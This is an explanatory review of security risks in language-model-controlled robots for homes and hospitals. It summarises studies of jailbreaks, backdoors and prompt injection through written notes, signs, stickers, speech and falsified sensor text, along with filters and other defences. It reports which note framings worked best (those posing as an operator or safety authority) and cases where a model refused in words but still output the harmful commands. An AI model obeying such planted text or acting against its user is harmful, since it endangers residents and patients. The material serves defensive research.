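# Security risks of robots controlled by language models in homes and hospitals

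## How a language model controls a robot and where outsiders can reach it

A language-model robot gets its plans or movements from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, or from a related model that also takes in images. The owner asks for something in ordinary speech instead of programming each task, and the model turns the request and camera images into instructions for the robot. Developers hope to use these robots for housework, elder care and hospital errands. Security researchers study them because other people's words, such as a sentence on a piece of paper or a voice from a television, can also reach the model through the cameras and microphones the robot uses to carry out its owner's requests.

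Using language models to control robots is a recent idea. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a review), Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort robots into three generations. Early industrial arms repeated a programmed path. Later machines used mathematical models of their own bodies and surroundings to plan routes without collisions. This worked well, but they could not interpret a phrase like "the bottle I left out last night". The third generation adds foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text and images. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model it had trained to output robot actions directly.

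### From the microphone to the motor

When a resident asks the robot to fetch the bottle from the kitchen counter, a microphone records the sound and a speech recogniser converts it into text. Gong and colleagues write this text as $u$, the task instruction. Their notation has no symbol for the conversion from sound to text, but that step is important for security because a plain transcript doesn't record who spoke. Unless the designer adds a check on the speaker, the same sentence produces the same $u$ whether it comes from the resident or a radio.

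The perception module $P$ turns the state of the room at time $t$, written $s_t$, into observations $o_t = P(s_t)$. These may be raw camera images or the output of an object detector that has marked a bottle, a counter and a sink.

The planner $G$ comes next. It takes the instruction and everything observed so far, and produces a plan:

$$p_t = G(u, o_{\le t})$$

For the bottle, the plan might be to go to the kitchen, find the bottle, grasp it, come back and hand it over. A policy $\Pi$ then uses the observations and the plan to pick the next action, $a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t)$, such as a small shift of the gripper to the left. A motion controller $K$ converts that action into commands the joints can physically carry out, $c_t = K(a_t, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. Finally, the hardware $E$ executes the commands, which puts the robot in a new state,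 $x_{t+1} = E(x_t, c_t)$.

Then the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes how the planner uses this feedback loop to confirm success, detect failure and correct the remaining steps. If the bottle has rolled behind the toaster, the next plan includes a search for it.

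Gong and colleagues add two components around this chain. Middleware, $W$, carries messages between the modules; many robots use the software framework ROS for this. External infrastructure, $I$, is everything the robot depends on outside its body, including cloud services, stored memory, software updates and online tools.

The resident's request $u$ appears only in the planner's formula. The policy works from the plan. The motion controller can check whether the arm can reach a point, but it has no information about whether anyone wanted the arm there. So if an outsider's words change the plan, the later stages in this basic design will carry out the changed plan as competently as the original, unless someone has built in a separate check.

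The history term $o_{\le t}$ also lets earlier observations affect the planner. If the robot's camera passes a handwritten sign in the hall, the sign may enter the planner's input and still be there when the robot reaches the counter. The person who wrote it doesn't have to time anything or even be in the building.

### Fixed skills and direct control

How much an attacker gains by changing a plan depends on what the planner can make the robot do. In the more conservative design, engineers write a fixed set of skills, such as "go to a place" or "grasp an object", and the language model only chooses among them and specifies details such as the place or object. SayCan, an early system that Huang and colleagues discuss, combined a language model's suggestions with estimates of what the robot could physically do in its current situation.

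A fixed list of skills limits the harm a robot can do. A robot with no pouring skill will not pour anything, whatever the planner outputs. The plan is also readable, so a program or a person can inspect it before the motors start. But a permitted skill can still cause harm if the planner fills in its blanks wrongly, for example by choosing the wrong object. If a bottle of water and a bottle of descaler stand side by side on the counter, the robot could use "grasp" and "hand over" to give someone the descaler instead of the water.

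A vision-language-action model removes the intermediate list. Gong and colleagues treat it as a single model spanning the planner and the policy, so in their terms the two formulas become something like $a_t = M_\theta(u, o_{\le t})$, where $M_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ its trained parameters. The model takes in images and words and outputs movements. There may be no written plan to inspect, so a check has to work on the movements themselves, a few centimetres at a time, where it is hard to tell whether the robot is using the water or the descaler.

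Many current systems combine the two designs. Google's Gemini Robotics family pairs a planner, Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"), with a separate vision-language-action model. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) explains that the planner can call a vision-language-action model, functions written by an outside developer, or Google Search. Search makes the robot considerably easier for outsiders to reach. When a robot looks up how to open an unfamiliar bottle cap, for example, it takes in text from a web page written by someone with no access to the house.

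Performance gives designers a reason to move away from fixed skills. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes an experiment that the data company Toloka ran on a two-armed robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 25% of attempts at the simpler of two tests when it had to select predefined motions from text descriptions. When it controlled the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. This is one vendor's experiment on one robot, and the two Astra figures come from different tests, so the size of the gap means little. The result is still a problem for security because the arrangement that is easiest to inspect performed worse.

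### Instructions and data in one sequence

When $G$ is a language model, the separation between orders, $u$, and observations, $o_{\le t}$, in the planner's formula is mostly notational. The software around the model converts the developer's rules, the resident's request, the camera images and any text from the web into tokens, which are small units of input, and joins them into one sequence. The model computes its output from the whole sequence.

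A well-written database program sends commands and user data along separate paths, which guarantees that a name typed into a form is treated as a name even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee. Developers insert markers that show which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give the first two priority. That training helps, but it produces only a learned tendency, whose reliability varies with the model and the input.

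A robot needs to use some of the writing it comes across to be useful. It reads labels to tell water from descaler. A "wet floor" sign should change its route, and a note on the counter saying that the bottle has gone off should change what it brings back. All of this text comes from someone other than the user, yet it should influence the plan. The designer wants the model to treat such text as information about the world and never as a command, but that distinction depends on meaning, context and who could plausibly have written the text. People also get this wrong, for example when they let a stranger into a building because he looks official and acts confidently.

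### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

Three kinds of attack recur in the literature, and they differ most usefully in what the attacker must be able to touch.

A jailbreak is a request phrased so that a model carries out what it was trained to refuse. The attacker, who may be the owner, must be able to give the robot instructions ($u$). Jailbreaking a robot is harder than jailbreaking a chatbot because the robot has to be able to execute the output. Huang and colleagues note that older chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist. BadRobot, an earlier study discussed in the same survey, found that a model could refuse an order in words and still output the commands to perform it, so a spoken refusal is poor evidence that the robot will not act.

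Prompt injection is text or speech from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The attacker does not need permission to command the robot, only a way to get words into the model's observations. Those words can come from a web page, stored memory, or ambient input, which is writing or sound in the surroundings that no authorised user addressed to the robot. The user's request can be harmless. For example, a resident might ask for a bottle, and the robot might follow a harmful instruction written on the kitchen wall. Researchers have measured how often such attacks succeed with both writing and speech.

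A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model during training and that a trigger later switches on. Planting one requires the most access, since the attacker must get at the training data or the model file before the robot uses the model. Setting it off may then take very little access. According to Huang and colleagues, the trigger can be an ordinary-looking command or something in the environment, so someone other than the attacker could set off the backdoor, perhaps without knowing it exists.

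These categories can overlap in a single incident. A guest who speaks to a robot that accepts any voice is supplying $u$, and the attack is a jailbreak if the model would normally refuse the order. If the microphone picks up the same words while the robot is working for someone else, the attack is prompt injection. This distinction matters when interpreting test results. Alongside its November 2026 robotics release, Google DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark of several hundred prompts disguised as normal requests. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, says the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attacks, compared with 82% for the earlier planner Gemini Robotics ER 2. That is a large improvement against cleverly phrased orders, but the benchmark does not measure resistance to prompt injection, such as instructions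 in a note on the refrigerator. The 99.5% score also applies only to Argon, and a different model moves the robot's arms.

Researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's parameters and the robot's software. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which language model the robot uses. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and works by speaking or typing to the robot. Huang and colleagues judge black-box attacks the most practical but often the weakest, because they take so much trial and error. That judgement fits a remote stranger better than someone who lives with the robot, who may know nothing about its internals but has plenty of time for trial and error.

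### Who can reach the robot

Computer security usually starts with defining a boundary, such as a locked server room or a company network, and working out who can cross it. Another review, *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), calls humanoid robots "perimeter-less assets" because people in hospitals, factories and public places can walk up to them. In a home, most of the people who might misuse the robot have already been let in through the front door.

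The table lists the realistic candidates and where in the chain each one's influence enters. Several need no technical skill at all.

| Who | What they can reach | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Guest staying in the home | Conversation with the robot; objects and writing in any room | $u$ and $o_t$ |
| Visitor passing through, such as a courier or a patient's relative | A few minutes of speech; text on clothing, parcels or a phone screen | $o_t$, and $u$ if the robot accepts any voice |
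| Child | The same as a guest, with more time and usually no harmful intent | $u$ and $o_t$ |
| Staff member, such as a carer, nurse or technician | A valid account; sometimes settings, ports and updates | $u$, $W$ and $I$ |
| Someone who leaves a note | Writing in the camera's view, hours or days later | $o_t$ |
| Whoever controls a loudspeaker, including a television or phone | Sound in the room, possibly from far away | $u$ or $o_t$ |
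| Network intruder | Messages between modules, cloud services, memory, updates | $W$ and $I$, then any later stage |

Children are the hardest case for a simple rule about authorised users. A robot should probably give a six-year-old a bottle of water when asked, but it should refuse to hand over a bottle of descaler, so permission has to depend on both the person and the object. Guests pose a similar problem, because they may reasonably ask for a drink but not ask what is in the bedroom drawer. Few families keep lists of who may do what, as hospitals do.

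Unlike everyone else in the table, the network intruder may not need to use language. An intruder who can send false messages over the middleware can command the motors without going through a language model, and a compromised cloud service could affect every robot that relies on it. The note on the counter reaches only one robot and anyone can see it, but it costs nothing and leaves no trace in a network log.

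Surve and colleagues divide a humanoid into seven layers, from the physical body through sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making and applications to the social interface, where people interact with it. They collected 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences across these layers. They found concrete countermeasures for attacks on sensors, such as false signals aimed at a laser rangefinder, but few validated remedies for the well-documented weaknesses of the social interface. Nearly everyone in the table can reach that layer. In 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid, which may reflect how few of these robots were in ordinary use as much as how safe they were.

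### What the robots can do in late 2026

An attacker can only misuse abilities the robot has, so the risk depends partly on what robots can do. Robots' abilities are changing quickly and very unevenly.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on general-purpose models. In this benchmark, language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include chess, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

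The average combines very different results for walking and for handling objects, and fetching the bottle requires both. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal in every episode. In the dishwasher task, which requires the robot to pick up one dish and set it in a rack, the models together succeeded in five of 90 episodes. None got any laundry into the washing machine. So a robot of this kind could very likely reach the kitchen, but it would have trouble picking up the bottle from the counter. This weakness gives limited protection against an attacker, because walking into the wrong room with a camera running, standing in a doorway or knocking a pan off a stove requires none of the finger control that these models lack.

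Dedicated robot models are better at handling objects. Google DeepMind released its newest vision-language-action model on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable. 凤凰网 reports that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids in a laboratory, and that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the task. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in sequence, with 96% success. The ER planner tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% figure covers or how long the trial ran. Picking parts from a factory bin is also very different from working in a kitchen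 where people move things every day.

Robots' capabilities are improving so quickly that any description of them will soon be out of date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks five benchmarks and reports the share of tasks that the best system completes in at least four out of five attempts. That share was 17% in August 2025, 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every architecture designed for robots. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real hardware remain unsolved.

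A model's skill at a task is a poor guide to how safely it will act during that task. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written tests, but they behaved much worse when controlling the robot and often misunderstood their surroundings. The researchers chose the situations to bring out failures, so the failure rates do not apply to real homes. However, the models behaved worse with the robot even though no attacker was present.

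Nearly all of this work is laboratory research, simulation or supervised trials. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is available only to Google's robotics partners. When Google DeepMind introduced the previous generation in July, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still follow pre-programmed sequences or have a human operator at the controls. Pepper, which Surve and colleagues describe as a widely deployed social humanoid, is a commercial product of an older kind, and its camera, microphones and network connection raise more concerns about privacy than about physical force.

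People outside laboratories can also build a robot controlled by a language model, because the parts are available separately. Unitree sells the G1, and Google has let any developer use its ER planner since September 2025. A hobbyist or a hospital's own engineers can connect a purchased body to a rented model, and quite possibly no manufacturer has tested that combination.

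## Written text in the room as an instruction

For a note or sign to make a robot act, the camera must capture the words legibly, the model must follow them, and the robot must be able to carry out the resulting action. Most studies test only one or two of these steps, which is one reason their attack success rates range from 0% to 100%.

### From the page to the planner

Suppose a visitor has left a note next to the bottle on the kitchen counter. Some robots read it with optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds the parts of an image that look like writing and converts them into a string of characters. The robot's software then adds that string to the planner's input, for example in a list of things the camera has picked up. The planner therefore receives the note as a line of characters, just like the transcript of the resident's request. It gets no information about the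 handwriting, the paper or the note's position beside the toaster unless the designer chose to record those details.

Other robots pass the photograph straight to a model that takes in images. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model as

$$y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))$$

where $I$ is the image and $p$ is the typed prompt, which includes the user's request. A vision encoder $f_v$ and a tokeniser $f_t$ convert the two into the same kind of numerical representation, and the language model $f_l$ computes the output $y$ from both. These models can read writing in pictures, so the note can affect $y$ without ever existing as a separate string. A filter that inspects typed text has nothing to inspect.

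On either route, the note changes only the observations, $o_t$, and not the resident's request, $u$, so a log of the conversation would contain nothing unusual.

Written text doesn't have to read like an order to influence a robot. In one of Burbano and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had to decide whether a small robot car should drive on. In its written explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the vehicle in front and the risk of a collision, but took a sign on that vehicle as a reason to think that moving forward was safe, so the sign worked partly as false evidence about the car's surroundings.

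In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used no order and falsified only the text that told the planner about its surroundings, such as an object's location. Compared with earlier attacks, theirs raised success rates by up to 89.32% when they counted altered plans, but by at most 43.69% when they counted what the robot brought about. A plan built on a false fact often fails because the object is out of reach or the action is impossible. The attacker must also corrupt the robot's internal record of the room, which requires more than writing something in the room. But telling a model to ignore any orders it finds there does not address this attack, because a false statement about a bottle's location is not an order.

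### When the model already has the text

The simplest experiments skip the camera and give the text directly to the model. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, did this with a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot follows a label directing it to zone A, and Dorzhiev added text intended to send it to zone B instead. One version explicitly told the model to ignore its first order, and two others imitated the formatting that software uses to mark instructions. Dorzhiev ran each version 100 times on each of five models. Without an attack, the robot drove to the correct zone every time with every model.

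| Model | Parameters (billions) | Open override | Imitated formatting, version 1 | Imitated formatting, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284, of which about 13 active at a time | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The experiment found no clear link between model size and resistance. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and the smallest model followed every attack, while two models in between resisted the open override completely. Dorzhiev suspects that training methods matter more than size. The experiment can show that a large model may be vulnerable, but it can't establish a trend because it tested only one model per size and mixed different model families and hosting companies.

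The 100 runs are also less informative than they look, because Dorzhiev set the models to produce their most likely output each time, so most of the runs repeat the same result. The extra runs do catch exceptions, such as DeepSeek, which had appeared to follow the last attack every time in a test of five runs but followed it in only 61% of the 100 runs. About 15 of those 100 runs timed out and counted as failures, so the rate among completed runs was about 72%. But Dorzhiev tested each model on only three attack texts, a very small sample of what people could write.

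RIPA also has no resident to give instructions, so the label is the robot's only source of orders. These results show how a model resolves a contradictory message, but they can't show whether the model would follow a note over a person's instructions.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) compares attacks through a robot's task with attacks through its observations, using a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o-mini controlled a robot that had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, while the attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg. In some runs the researchers put the attack text in the task itself, as if someone had tampered with the request. In others they left the task unmodified and put the attack text only among the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall. Their success rate is the share of the attacker's listed actions that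 the robot completed, so 50% can mean that it broke one of the two objects in every run.

A bare instruction scored 50% when placed in the task and 20% when placed in the observations, so the model gave some priority to the user's request. That priority disappeared with three of the four more persuasive framings. Their scores ranged from 50% to 70% and differed by at most ten percentage points between the two placements. The fourth framing, a false report of a fault in the fridge, rarely produced the action the attacker wanted, but in nine of ten runs the robot achieved neither the attacker's goal nor its own.

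The position of the text mattered much more when the attacker's goal took four steps in a fixed order, ending with a knife inside a closed microwave. Text in the observations scored 15% on average, compared with 63% for the two-object goal, while text in the task still scored between 35% and 60%. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the robot's design. A planning module reads the task, but observations reach only the module that picks the next action. A notice on the wall was therefore better at causing a quick act than a long sequence, but some harmful acts, such as dropping a glass or letting go of someone's walking frame, take only one step.

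In 10 of the 80 runs in this part of the study, the robot finished both the household's job and the attacker's. All ten would have passed a check that looked only at whether the food had reached the fridge.

The study also tested a single model controlling several robots. When two robots shared one call to the model, attack text in the first robot's observations led the second robot to carry out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs, although the second robot's observations contained none. Text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. Nagaraja and colleagues argue that this is because the model has already chosen the first robot's action when it processes the second robot's text. That is doubtful, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. The data would also fit a tendency to assign extra tasks to the second robot, which did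 most of the attacker's work even when both robots had the text.

Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the attack from spreading, although the robot that had the attack text still followed it. In a repeat of the experiment, the second robot joined in during three of five runs with a shared call and none with separate calls. But a more carefully tailored text reached the second robot through their shared memory, and that robot acted on it in one of five runs. A hospital that runs its delivery robots from one central planner would need to consider the same problem.

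Nagaraja and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because the simulated robot had no text recognition. They wrote the words straight into its list of observations, so glare, distance or a badly placed jug couldn't keep it from reading them. The bound applies only to these texts, this model and this kitchen, and a better-worded note could succeed more often. Each condition also had only five runs, so chance strongly affects the rates. Five successes out of five are consistent with a true rate of about one half.

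### Notes on a real table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) later tested printed notes in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They set up a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a robot arm. They placed the notes below the baskets, photographed the scene from above, and asked a model which item the arm should pick up and where it should go. They used 20 attack notes and one harmless note, with three arrangements of the table and three wordings of the request, for 5,670 trials in all. The attack notes worked in 5.0% of trials on Qwen3-VL-32B, 27.0% on GPT-4o and 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

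These averages cover notes with very different effects. Ordinary-looking labels, such as one naming a collection point, never changed the result in 1,350 trials. Notes written as if they came from an operator, a control system or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the request. The most effective note averaged an 80% success rate across all three models. A resident who labels a shelf is therefore unlikely to misdirect the robot by accident, at least in a setting like this one. An attacker who can test notes on the same model beforehand will do much better than the average.

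Results were worse when requests were more detailed. Gemini's overall rate was 21.3% when the user only asked for a fruit to go in the blue basket and 41.2% when the user gave the whole sorting rule. Some of the increase came from notes that replaced the rule, which had no effect when the request didn't include a rule.

Samarakoon and colleagues then separated noticing a note from obeying it:

$$P(\text{follows note}) \approx P(\text{mentions note}) \times P(\text{follows note} \mid \text{mentions note})$$

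GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of its explanations and followed it in 76.7% of those cases. Gemini mentioned it more often, in 52.1%, but followed it in only 56.4% of those. The two models had similar overall rates of following the note, but for different reasons, so each would need a different remedy. Qwen mentioned the note in only 24.2% of its explanations and followed it in only 20.7% of those cases. The researchers detected mentions by searching for keywords in the models' short explanations, so a model may have read a note without mentioning it.

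This test is one of the closest to household work, but the models received only still photographs. The arm never moved, and the camera had a clear view of the note every time.

### Distance, angle and light

A note in a real room may be far away, tilted or half hidden. RIPA offers little evidence on whether a robot could read such a note, although Dorzhiev lists vision as one of its three channels. The visual test used five computer-generated images, and the OCR software read all of them almost perfectly, including a blurred one. Technical problems prevented a full test with a camera.

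CHAI provides better evidence, though on drones and vehicles. It assumes an attacker who can display a sign, knows the model's prompt and can send the model test questions. Burbano and colleagues wrote software that searched for wording and colours that worked across many views of a scene, then tried the resulting signs on images the software hadn't used. GPT-4o chose the attacker's option in 71.4% of images when picking a roof for a drone's emergency landing, 81.9% when driving, and 91.0% when searching for a police car from the air. Without the signs, it did so in 0% to 2.1%. The smaller InternVL2.5 chose the attacker's option in 51% to 67% of images, but it also did so in 15% to 33% without a sign. The signs therefore added between 18 and 52 percentage points.

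For the physical test, the researchers printed the signs and used a small robot car with another vehicle parked in its way. GPT-4o gave the command to drive on in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the parked vehicle, 92.5% when it was off to the side, and 4.3% when there was no sign. InternVL gave the command in 54.3% of cases with the sign on the vehicle, 42.1% with it off to the side, and 17.4% without it. The researchers calculated these rates from photographs that the car's camera took in different positions and lighting, so the rates measure commands, not collisions. In a separate simulation of the whole flight of a drone, a sign diverted the drone to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

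How much preparation a sign needs depends on the task. In drone landings controlled by GPT-4o, the best wording in plain black and white succeeded in 25.5% of the images used to design the signs. This rose to 72.8% when the software also chose the colours. In the search for the police car, plain signs had a success rate of 86.5%. The researchers don't know why appearance matters so much. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, calls the models a black box in UC Santa Cruz's article *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

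A household robot has more trouble getting a clear view than a car facing a sign, because it moves among furniture and looks for small objects. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested such a robot in simulated homes. The robot identified objects with CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. CLIP responds to writing as well as appearance, so a sticker with the word "cup" on it can score as highly as a cup. The robot can then find the wrong object while searching for what the resident asked for. This doesn't require a planner to obey the sticker, because the text acts as a false label rather than an instruction.

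The researchers placed one sticker with the requested object's name on it along the robot's likely path. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes. It took the sticker itself in 37 of them and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. The attack failed in the remaining 19 episodes because a poor viewing angle, an obstruction or bad framing kept the sticker's score too low.

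One clear view of the sticker was enough to mislead the robot, because it stored the false label in its map of the home. It sometimes explored for several more seconds before returning to the stored position. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest checking the object again just before the robot grasps it, but they didn't test this. The sticker was still in view at that point, so the same model might well repeat its mistake.

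The 68% rate comes from a modified robot. The original used a different object detector, which isn't vulnerable to written text, and the researchers added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it. The rate also excludes 1,140 of 1,199 episodes, which the researchers discarded because the robot failed at an earlier stage even without a sticker. An actual robot of this quality would therefore have been far more likely to fail on its own than because of an attack.

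### Sound and range readings as text

A planner can also receive text from speech. In RIPA's second channel, a synthetic voice spoke the three attacks, the Whisper speech recogniser transcribed them, and DeepSeek received the transcripts. DeepSeek followed the first two attacks in all 30 runs each and the third in 29 of 30, with the one failure caused by a timeout. Whisper had badly garbled the third message, with a word error rate of 91.7%, so a poor transcript doesn't necessarily protect the robot. However, Dorzhiev recorded and transcribed each message only once, with no room noise, which leaves open how well spoken attacks would work in real rooms.

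The third channel converts distance measurements into text. The robot's lidar, a laser rangefinder, takes 360 readings around it. Software sorts them into eight directions, describes each as clear or close, and adds the description to the model's standing instructions. Dorzhiev fed in false readings in three patterns, and DeepSeek responded as intended in all 90 runs. It turned left when an obstacle seemed to be ahead and stopped when obstacles seemed to be on every side. It also stopped when every direction except straight ahead seemed blocked.

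A robot should turn away from an obstacle if the readings are true, but nothing compared them with the camera or with earlier readings. This attack also requires access to the robot's middleware, and an intruder with that access could bypass the model and command the wheels directly. Dorzhiev points out that false readings would be harder to spot afterwards than direct commands, because the robot would appear in the log to be sensibly avoiding obstacles.

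### Filters and what they cost

Dorzhiev also built a filter that checks recognised text before it reaches the model. The first stage looks for suspicious words and patterns and immediately blocks any message that names both zones. It sends other suspicious messages to a second language model, which judges whether they are safe. The filter reduced the average success rate of the three original attacks across the five models from 83.5% to zero, and it let through all 20 harmless commands in a small test.

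Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised messages 30 times each. In 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%, the message got past the filter and the robot followed it. All 58 came from two messages that matched none of the first stage's rules, so the second model never checked them. Three other messages got past the filter, but the robot's model didn't act on them. The filter therefore missed five of the 19 messages, and a more compliant model might have followed more of them.

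The rule against naming both zones accounted for nine of the 14 messages that the filter blocked. In a home, the same rule would block a request to take the bottle from the kitchen to the bedroom. The 20 harmless commands each named only one zone, so the test couldn't have detected this problem. Even for such simple commands, no false alarms in 20 attempts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

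Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simpler defences against their printed notes. The table shows how often each model still followed a note.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model in a separate call whether the plan fits the request | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
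| Covering all detected text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text worked perfectly in a task that required no reading. In the kitchen, it would hide the words that distinguish water from descaler, and Samarakoon and colleagues list medication labels and food packaging as problem cases. Telling the model to ignore writing could cause a similar problem if it ignores too much. The separate check keeps the labels readable, which probably makes it the most useful of the three for a home, but it uses the same model to examine the same note, so the note may mislead it too. None of these defences was tested against an attacker who knew about them and had adapted the notes.

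In *CHAI*, the slides for their conference talk, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection for vehicles, which have to read stop signs. They also ask how a robot could tell which signs are legitimate, given that some signs move. Checking separately whether an action is permitted avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require knowing who wrote the sign.

### From the tests to a kitchen or ward

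No single study covers the whole path from a note in an ordinary room to a physical act by a household robot. RIPA's main experiment and the kitchen study assume the robot has already read the text. The tabletop study stops before the arm moves. Iranmanesh and Liu follow the robot through a complete task, but in a simulator that attaches an object to the gripper without modelling contact. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only simulation tests for PINA, an attack on navigation, and for a benchmark of jailbreaks placed in the environment. For CHAI, it lists tests in both simulation and physical scenes.

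Some of the missing steps would lower the success rates. In the kitchen study, nearly every harmful action the model attempted succeeded, but breaking a mug there takes a single software command. A physical arm would have to find, reach and grip the mug first, and it could fail at any of these steps. Poor viewing angles would lower the rates further.

A written note is more likely to work the longer it stays up. A robot might pass a note on the refrigerator 50 times in a week. If each pass had an independent 5% chance of success, the note would have a 92% chance of working at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because a model tends to respond to the same words in the same way, so the passes aren't independent. But repeated passes still help the attacker, because the robot may be able to read the note from one angle when it couldn't from another.

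The studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and none tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it is hard to say how newer models would change these results. Developers may well have trained these models to resist instructions from untrusted text, but the models may also be better at reading small or distant writing. Burbano and colleagues thought that GPT-4o followed their signs in new scenes more often than InternVL because it read them better. Qwen's 5% on the tabletop test shows that a low rate is possible without any added defence, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, followed most of RIPA's attacks. A hospital or family would need results for the exact model in its robot, and new results after each update.

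Most text in a home kitchen is on packaging and labels, and it resembles the notes that never succeeded in the tabletop study. A hospital ward has many notices that give orders on the hospital's behalf, such as a sign on an isolation room or an instruction not to feed a patient before surgery. A robot has to respect these notices, but their tone is similar to that of the attack notes that worked best.

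Burbano and colleagues argue that accepting instructions only from known people can work in a household but fails in open places such as streets. A hospital ward falls between the two, because the hospital knows its staff but patients and visitors come and go, and any of them could tape a written instruction to a door.

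## Speech and sound as an instruction

A voice can reach a robot from behind, from the next room or from a television, while a note has to stay where the robot's camera can read it. Speech also leaves nothing for anyone to find afterwards. Manufacturers want robots to act on speech. According to 1X's sales page, *NEO Home Robot*, owners of the company's humanoid can start chores with a button or a simple verbal command.

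### What a transcript leaves out

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that giving the language model a transcript instead of the sound itself remains popular because it is modular and works with existing text models, but it discards acoustic information.

Suppose a robot in the kitchen is reaching for a bottle when someone says "stop". The transcript contains only that word. It doesn't show who spoke, whether they were beside the robot's arm or upstairs, whether they were frightened or laughing, or whether they were talking to the robot or to the dog. A person in the kitchen would use all of this information within a second.

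The transcript may contain words that nobody said. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues gave the Whisper recogniser sounds without speech. Whisper's large-v3 version returned text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers produced text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise, while a system trained to recognise uncertain sound did so for 4.5%. Whisper's invented text often consists of fillers and subtitle phrases, so household noise is unlikely to produce a command for a robot, but a transcript is still weak evidence that a person is in the room.

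One remedy is to give the model the sound itself, which some newer models accept, though they may not use the extra information. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, tested six such models on 400 pairs of recordings. In one recording in each pair, a user close to the microphone gave a command. In the other, a different and more distant voice gave the same command after a short pause, and the model was supposed to stay silent. The best model stayed silent in only 14% of these cases, and it often chose the wrong action for the real user too. Another model took almost no account of who was speaking. It chose the right action for the user 96% of the time but ignored the bystander only 1% of the time.

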